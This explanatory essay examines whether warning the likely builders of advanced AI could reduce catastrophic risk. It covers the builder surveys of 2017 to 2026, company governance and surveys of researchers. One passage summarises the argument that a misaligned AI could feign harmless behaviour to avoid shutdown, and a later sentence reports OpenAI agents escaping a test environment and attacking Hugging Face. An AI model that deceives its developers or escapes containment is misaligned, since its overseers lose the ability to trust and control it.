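# Informing the likely builders of advanced AI about catastrophic risk

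## The question and where it came from

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that one way to prevent this is to talk to the organisations most likely to build such AI. Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as skilled humans. A builder is a company, state project or research group with a realistic chance of being among the first to make it. If there are only a few builders, someone could in principle explain the danger to each of them and persuade them to work differently. These attempts are called outreach, and include private conversations, meetings, essays, open letters and demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving.

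Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the main sources of catastrophic risk into four categories, one of which is malicious use. The case for outreach grew out of a different worry, that well-meaning developers could cause a disaster without intending or foreseeing it. If that can happen, what the developers know affects the risk.

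### Why some researchers expect danger by default

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, contains a short version of the argument. The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn of AI that is indifferent to people, and dismiss the robot rebellion as science fiction. People need scarce resources to survive, and a very capable AI may have other uses for them. A system that harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some goal of its own would leave nothing for human life, even if it hated no one. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, state the premise more plainly, writing that machines that come to control the future "may not share our values".

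The 2010 paper argues that testing may not reveal the problem to a developer. A system with the wrong goals could imitate harmless behaviour while it was weak, since its developers would otherwise shut it down and it would never reach those goals. Good early conduct is therefore poor evidence of good conduct later. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. On this argument, a team can fail at alignment while believing that it has succeeded.

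Software can also run fast and in many copies, and Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that there might be a glut of hardware by the time anyone wrote the crucial program. An AI that could do AI research could also improve AI, including itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Humans are, in the paper's phrase, "the first and possibly dumbest species" able to produce a technological civilisation, so there is no obvious reason for the process to stop at their level. The process might run its course before researchers and policy-makers had worked out adequate safety measures.

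Yudkowsky and colleagues knew that the loop need not explode. Better AI improves AI research, but the easy improvements come first and later ones take more work. In a toy model, AI does all the research, the speed of research depends only on the quality of the software, and each doubling of the total research ever done yields r doublings of software quality. Progress runs away if r is above 1, and continues but keeps losing pace if r is below 1. If r is 2, each doubling of total research takes half as long as the one before, while if r is one half, each takes about 40 per cent longer.

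Whether an intelligence explosion would happen is unsettled. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the evidence suggests feedback could outrun diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

Other critics accept fast progress but doubt that it would happen in one place. The economist Robin Hanson disputes the "local" version of the story, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and leaves everyone else behind. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, counts him among the best-informed sceptics. Hanson's objection matters for outreach because, if progress comes from many people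 across a whole economy, persuading a single team changes little, however dangerous the technology may be. The physicist David Deutsch sees no reason to single out AI, because the world already holds billions of general intelligences. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of such objections, replies that speed, copying and the ability to coordinate on one goal would be transformative even if machines were no cleverer than people.

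People have also disagreed about what kind of system a builder would build. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, debated this by telephone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute. In the published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky described an AI that works like Google Maps, in which the user states a goal and the system only reports the best route. Tallinn replied that a trivial extra program could turn this adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out. Karnofsky granted that this was probably true, but he thought an owner would have better uses for the system. He was more afraid that a person would use it to take control of the world. The disagreement affects what a warning should contain. If Tallinn is right, a decent builder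 who misunderstands the technology is dangerous. If Karnofsky is right, a decent builder is mostly safe, and the main danger is someone who would ignore the warning.

These objections concern how quickly the danger would arrive and how many people would contribute to it, but none of them implies that advanced AI is safe. Outreach could still make sense without an intelligence explosion, as long as the danger is real and there are few enough builders to talk to.

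### The problem as it looked around 2011

The Singularity Institute at first hoped its analysis would steer scientists, graduate students and funding agencies, rather than companies. The 2010 paper mentions that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had raised the possibility of restricting dangerous technologies worldwide. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, because AI promised large benefits and a competitive advantage to whoever had it. They mainly proposed promoting "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. They also wanted to seed research on stable brain emulations, models of AI risk, and institutions, including ways to avoid an arms race "won by the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed".

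The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has the same slant. It describes the institute as the only organisation devoted to reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and explains in some detail how staff would find talent by visiting universities and mathematics olympiads, befriending professors, and cultivating donors and readers of the institute's website. It mentions companies as possible sponsors of the institute's annual conference, but has no item for approaching AI developers with a warning.

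Staff had explained why a few months earlier, in an interview whose notes Karnofsky (2011) published. They described the mission as making sure that somebody builds Friendly AI before anybody builds the unfriendly kind, and they hesitated to publish anything generally useful for building AI because it could help the wrong project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, was about to attend a conference on general AI at Google, hoping to meet people for a future team. Jasen Murray, a staff member, commented in the margin that he assumed "AI safety outreach" was also a significant goal. The institute was spending roughly half a million dollars a year. Karnofsky told its staff that the more famous people who ought to know better mostly seemed to ignore its arguments.

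Another difficulty was that nobody knew whom to warn. Tallinn had talked with AI developers and reported that they "aren't necessarily aware of these issues", which is about as direct an argument for outreach as any from the period. Yet when asked whether the institute should raise awareness or build safety tools, he chose tools. Dario Amodei, who joined the call with Karnofsky, suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon produce insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted it, with a possible exception for Google, and said he would look to neuroscientists and to start-ups working on general AI. He was partly right about the start-ups. The 2010 paper had treated AI as mainly a software problem awaiting new insight, in which case almost anyone could have been the first to build it. But the leading systems of the 2020s took enormous amounts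 of hardware, which left considerably fewer candidates.

Tallinn had compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and that the actions people associate with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". When they spoke by telephone in 2011, neither would have known that Amodei would go on to co-found Anthropic, one of the companies now building frontier AI.

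On 1 April 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, posted *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a list of 25 open questions about strategy, on the website LessWrong. The eighth is how people working on these risks should deal with governments and corporations, and whether they can learn anything from the engineer Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology. Another is how to reduce the risk of an arms race, and another is which problems are safe to discuss in public. The second question is which technologies to encourage, and whether to "push" on whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would. Further down, the list includes the related worry that work on emulation might instead produce brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms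 from the brain without copying any individual. The list gives no answers, and Muehlhauser asked his readers which three to five questions looked easiest to make progress on.

### A chain of five links

Put together, the questions about builders describe a strategy with five steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Somebody identifies the right builder, early enough for it to matter.
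2. The warning reaches the people there who make the decisions.
3. It convinces them.
4. They act differently as a result, in spite of investors, colleagues and their own ambitions.
5. What they do lowers the total risk, given how their rivals respond.

The fifth link is the easiest to forget. AI development may be a race in which each builder gains from being first and taking care slows a builder down. If a careful builder stops for a year and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be worse off even though the first four links held.

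Because all five links have to hold, their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each link had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of the whole chain holding would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 per cent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, used the same method to estimate the risk itself. *AI Probability Trees* summarises his estimates, which he no longer fully endorses. He split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, with probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent. Most of these look high individually, but their product is about 5 per cent.

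Giving each of the five links an even chance is a simplification. Four links at 90 per cent and one at 5 would also give about 3 per cent, but nearly all the effort should then go to the weak link. That is a good reason to examine the links separately before arguing about their combined probability.

The multiplication can also make outreach look less promising than it is. Outreach can be repeated, and ten independent attempts at 3 per cent each would give about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, though real attempts are far from independent because the builders read the same essays, hire from one another and face the same rivals. A warning that changes nothing today may also shorten the delay later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends raising awareness early so that people need less time to get up to speed when decisions have to be made.

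A 3 per cent chance is also not negligible when the stakes are global, and people buy insurance against less likely events. Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute that he would not support a project on the basis of an infinitesimal chance of an astronomical benefit, and its staff agreed, but 3 per cent is far from infinitesimal.

But outreach can also do harm, which the chain leaves out. The net effect is P × B − H, where P is the probability that all five links hold, B is the reduction in risk if they do, and H is the expected harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success would cut the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. At P = 3 per cent, the expected benefit is about 0.3 points. If there is also a one in ten chance that the warning inspires a new competitor whose entry adds 3 points of risk, the expected harm is 0.3 points, which cancels the benefit.

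A warning about a powerful technology can draw people to it, a danger called an attention hazard. This can happen even when the chain is incomplete. A listener who accepts that AI will be immensely powerful but dismisses the claim that it will be dangerous has broken the third link, and may still found an AI company. Trying to build the safe version first has similar drawbacks. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* and the discussion under it raise several: the attempt spurs competitive people to build their own AI, ideas and code leak to groups who care less about safety, and campaigning against AI while building one is awkward.

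### What to ask for

How well the last two links hold depends on what the builder is asked to do. The mildest request is to take more care while the work goes on, such as through more testing, tighter security and more alignment research. A delay request goes further and asks a builder to stop, postpone or slow a specified kind of work. A builder could also be asked to support some other technology. Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, to change the order in which they arrive. One example is the proposal that brain emulation should come before advanced AI.

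Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, offers a way to compare such requests by how many people must cooperate for a strategy to work. One determined and well-funded group can speed up a desirable technology. Slowing a dangerous one takes a majority of those involved, and halting it tends to take everybody, which Yudkowsky considered impossible. By that measure, a request that a single builder delay is weak at the fifth link. A conditional commitment is meant to fix this weakness. The builder promises to slow down or stop if stated conditions hold, often that its rivals do the same. The builder gives up little while its rivals press on, so the promise is easier to obtain than a unilateral halt, but for the same reason it may never take effect.

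## Who is likely to build advanced AI

Training a leading AI system takes a great deal of computing power, money, skilled labour and data, which limits who is likely to build advanced AI. Computing power, or compute, is the largest cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, reports that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined (*In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50% of the cost of running an AI company*). Skilled researchers are also scarce, but they can resign and take what they know to a new company. Data is harder to compare because developers disclose little about what they train on.

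A likely builder, then, is an organisation that has all of these or could soon get them. Earlier lists of candidates also included professors and hobbyists.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to list every active project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Working only from published material, he searched the web and went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. The three largest were DeepMind, a London company owned by Google; the Human Brain Project, an academic consortium based in Lausanne; and OpenAI, then a non-profit in San Francisco.

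Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, which is a generous standard. The new list had 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries. The US had 32 of the projects and China had five.

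The increase from 45 to 72 projects mostly reflects better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 were already active in 2017. Adding these and one other that had since stopped raises the 2017 total to 70, so the field had barely grown.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also recorded how each project dealt with safety. "Active" projects had dedicated safety efforts, "moderate" ones acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts, and "dismissive" ones argued that safety concerns were mistaken. The 2017 figures below use the 2020 coding.

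| Stance on safety | Baum's 2017 list | 2017 list with later finds | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No position found | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

Only a quarter of the 2020 projects were active on safety, but very few were openly hostile to it. More than half had published nothing from which the researchers could judge, and a project may attend to safety without announcing it.

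Most of these projects were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some looked like one person's hobby. Only four had roughly 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, another brain-simulation project in Lausanne. The two surveys give a good picture of who said they were trying to build AGI, but not of who was able to.

Fitzgerald and colleagues' biggest omission was a deliberate one. They left out projects that did only deep learning, unless those projects declared AGI as their aim. Deep learning trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and it is the method behind today's leading systems. There were too many such projects to examine individually, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. The choice was reasonable, but it meant that the team making the most relevant progress could be left off the list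 because it had not declared AGI as its aim.

### The leading developers in late 2026

As of late 2026, computing power is the starting point for a roster of likely builders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents; one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The last column of the table compares the roster with Baum's list.

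| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | On Baum's 2017 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Yes, as DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | No, began in 2021 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Only an earlier Facebook project, CommAI |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | No, began in 2023 as xAI |

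The ranges are wide because Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their hardware goes to their AI laboratories, so outsiders cannot be sure whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead. The totals include the computing power used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's in 2025. Even so, a million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years.

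Staying in this group costs more every year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI also reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. A newcomer without such income needs an investor or a parent company willing to cover its losses.

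The leading companies differ less in their models' capabilities than in their spending. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) reports that the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic tie at about 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, and describes the frontier as a two-horse race. That probably underrates Google, which has more computing power than Anthropic and had just been trading the lead with it.

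None of these companies has clearly built advanced AI yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch's staff tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from their own work, and no model met the standard they would expect of an employee. The list of likely builders is therefore still a forecast, and it assumes that today's leaders will be among the first to build advanced AI.

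New laboratories may prove that assumption wrong, and former staff of the leading laboratories have founded several of them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. PYMNTS reports that Thinking Machines released a lower-cost model in November 2026.

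### Chinese developers and state programmes

China has several serious developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Chinese developers are also short of chips, since American export controls restrict what they can buy. Huawei makes the main domestic alternative. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's centre in Tennessee, and less than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2023. Horinger is only one site, however, and Chinese developers also get foreign chips, some of them illegally. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with smugglers having moved more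 than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

How strong these developers become depends partly on US export decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Unexpected companies can also emerge as developers. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question.

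A state could also build advanced AI itself, but there is little public evidence of this. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two projects entirely within a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nine projects had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research, and there was no public sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They added that their search would not have found a secret programme.

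China's best-documented state effort since then is "East Data, West Computing", a national plan to expand data centres, which Hanso (2025) describes for an Estonian defence think tank. The plan aimed for 300 exaflops of computing capacity in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Such a plan makes the state a supplier to AI builders, and would let it build advanced AI sooner if it later decided to do so.

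### Could anyone have picked them out in 2017?

Someone who wrote to all 45 projects on Baum's list would have reached two of the five developers that Epoch now tracks, OpenAI and DeepMind, and a team at Facebook that was not the laboratory Meta runs today. They would have missed Anthropic and xAI, which did not exist yet. In China, the surveys covered Baidu and Tencent but not Alibaba, and DeepSeek was founded years later. Of the original 45 projects, 12 were inactive by 2020.

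That would have made a poor mailing list. Writing only to the three largest projects would have worked better, because two of them are among today's leaders. Size was a better guide than declared ambition, even though Baum and his colleagues could measure it only roughly, mainly by counting staff. It was still not a reliable guide, since the third large project, the Human Brain Project, is not among today's leaders.

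People turned out to be easier to identify than organisations. In 2017 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all had roles at OpenAI, and they went on to lead OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Someone who had talked seriously with OpenAI's leadership that year would have reached the future heads of three of the five companies, including two that did not yet exist. This is hindsight, and OpenAI might have faded as other large projects did. Still, it suggests that outreach to a strong research group can carry over to companies its members found later.

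The likely builders are probably easier to identify now. Very large data centres are visible from space, and Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate their capacity. According to Epoch, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use.

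Epoch AI also finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier developers. A company that already owns chips could move them to a frontier project faster than a start-up could buy its own. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle therefore belong on a list of possible builders as well as suppliers. Such a list can also miss secret projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that were active in 2017 but not publicly visible at the time.

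### Who inside a company can stop the work

A company's name is not yet an address. Several groups of people can stop a training run or a release, and their powers differ.

A company decides internally whether to use its chips for a training run. The chief executive can stop a run, and so can the research leaders to whom the chief executive delegates such decisions. Outsiders may not know about it. Parekh describes a chart that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026, in which an unreleased internal model already outperforms every released one at predicting text. Someone with authority only over releases has no say over such a model while it stays inside the company.

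Releases give more people a chance to object, and a company can limit who gets access to a model. OpenAI offered its security model GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. Someone asking for caution can therefore ask for a narrower release, which is a smaller sacrifice for the company than cancelling the release.

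Boards have the strongest formal powers but have not always been able to use them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Meta has nothing comparable, because Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him most of the votes.

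Safety staff usually advise on decisions and seldom make them. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 went further than most by having a Responsible Scaling Officer decide with the chief executive whether the company could go ahead with a model. They had to tell the board and the trust their decision before acting on it. But the episode at OpenAI suggests that ordinary researchers may together have more power than any safety officer if enough of them are prepared to resign.

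Investors can put pressure on a company, although few could give it orders. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, selling about $93.5 billion to the market and another $26 billion privately to seven firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts the company's valuation at $1.3 trillion, so the seven bought only about 2 per cent of it. Their position as suppliers probably matters more than their shares. A company that rents its computers depends on its suppliers, although a supplier that cut it off would lose a very large customer. Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor, so it is hard to predict what Google would do if it thought that Anthropic was being reckless.

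Governments could override all of these people, but in late 2026 American governments were still acquiring the power to do so. FORSMILE reports that New York's attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the state's AI safety law from January 2027. Hashim and colleagues describe Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI laboratories. The White House had a voluntary scheme that reviewed certain frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks. A governor or a federal official could therefore be worth warning, though in most cases the people able to halt a particular training run still worked for the company running it.

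### Open weights and falling costs

All these powers end when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. In cyber capabilities, the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February, and about as well on longer exercises as one from November 2025. In October, Epoch put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures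 cannot show whether the gap is still narrowing.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The lag limits what outreach can achieve by persuading the leaders to show restraint. Even if all five companies in the table kept a dangerous capability to themselves, open-weight developers at their current pace would publish something similar about half a year later. After that, nobody could list everyone who had it. Open-weight developers might take longer if some of their progress comes from copying the leaders.

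However, only a few people decide to publish weights, and they can be persuaded or regulated like anyone else. Alibaba kept the weights of its Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, which shows that a developer's policy can vary from one model to the next. Outreach that covers only the five American companies misses the people who make these decisions. The White House scheme does not yet cover open models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

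Cheaper computing is also increasing the number of companies that could build advanced AI, though more slowly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's entire fleet had the computing power of about 103,000 H100 chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about two million H100s, or about 19 times as much. Many more companies can now assemble the computing power that only a few could in 2023, although the amount needed to lead keeps rising.

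The number of people outreach must persuade therefore depends on which systems pose the danger. If the first advanced AI determines what happens next, as the theory of an intelligence explosion suggests, only a handful of companies matter, and most of them are known. If any system above a certain level of capability is dangerous, whoever builds it, outreach must persuade those same companies and more each year. Each additional company also makes it harder for the others to hold back.

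## What the builders know and believe about the risk

Hearing of a risk, understanding the argument for it, assigning it a probability and acting on it are different things. An engineer at an AI company may have heard that AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to explain why anyone thinks so. Her manager may know the argument well and consider the chance negligible. The chief executive may put the chance at 10 per cent and carry on as before. An outsider who wants to influence any of them has to know what is missing. An article can make people aware of the risk, but those who already believe in it and do nothing probably need something else.

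### Awareness and understanding

Most AI researchers have heard of AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, with a response rate of 17 per cent. It asked them to rate their familiarity with AI safety from 0 (never heard of it) to 4 (worked on it). On average they reported moderate familiarity, and 68 per cent wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. But the survey defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust, so someone who had spent years making image classifiers more reliable could have claimed to know the subject well. High scores are therefore weak evidence that respondents knew the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

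Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested this more directly by asking 111 AI experts about particular concepts. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues' worry about an indifferent AI that uses up the world's energy depends on this idea. Yet 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of them accepted the conclusion without knowing the name of one of its main premises. They may have known the idea without the term, since it is easy to see that a machine can't finish a job after someone switches it off.

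Field also found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned. That is encouraging for outreach if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, but people who are already worried about a subject also tend to read more about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which explains the methods of a much larger, long-running survey of AI researchers, reports evidence against a link. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. The two surveys measured different things, and a median can hide differences among the more extreme answers. Still, together they give only weak support to the hope that researchers will worry more once someone explains the concepts to them.

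Some researchers consider the argument for an intelligence explosion and reject it. A 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked researchers how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Twenty-nine per cent thought it likely or quite likely, 21 per cent thought the chances about even, and half thought it unlikely.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps among the field's experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Karnofsky and Tallinn had a similar argument in 2011. Companies have since begun using AI agents to negotiate contracts and contact suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This makes it harder to maintain that AI will only ever give advice, although an agent may still be controllable.

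### What probability AI researchers give

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | Outcome in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Long-run effect "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | 5% |
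| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | As in 2023 | 10% |

The latest results came out in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

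The median doubled between the last two surveys, but opinion probably changed much less, since the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so medians tend to jump from one round number to the next. Of all answers, 51 per cent were 10 per cent or higher. Had that share been two percentage points smaller, the combined median would have been below 10 per cent.

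Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version and one limited to the next hundred years both had a median of 5 per cent, while a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI had a median of 10 per cent. These medians are incoherent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No respondent saw more than one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that another team had obtained a median of 2 per cent with a similar question.

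Forecasts of when AI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. In the latest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, according to Portfolio, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2098. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers have no settled forecast.

Portfolio also describes a separate survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still spend more time worrying about disinformation, which 83 per cent of AI Impacts respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern.

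The other big problem is non-response, because researchers who worry about AI might well have been keener to fill in the 2023 survey, which *Scientific American* criticised in an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Some known biases would lower the estimates instead. People who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates but were less likely to respond. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken part because of it, and their median was the same as everyone else's.

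These are good arguments against a large bias, but they can't show what the people who didn't respond think. In the latest survey, about 760 people, under 4 per cent of those invited, gave a figure of 10 per cent or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before it began, while AI researchers asked nearly the same question in 2023 averaged 16.2 per cent.

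Portfolio reports that the surveys probably under-represent staff of the leading companies, who matter most here, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The answers also predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers that October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll can't show whether the July incident changed researchers' minds, because its sample was small and it used a different question from the earlier surveys.

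### What the leaders of the companies have said

Most of the figures attributed to prominent people come from lists compiled by others, and these are not very reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives him 50. The first list gives Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, 46 per cent, and the second gives him 50. In 2023 Christiano himself put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. The 46 per cent was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any means, within ten years of building powerful AI.

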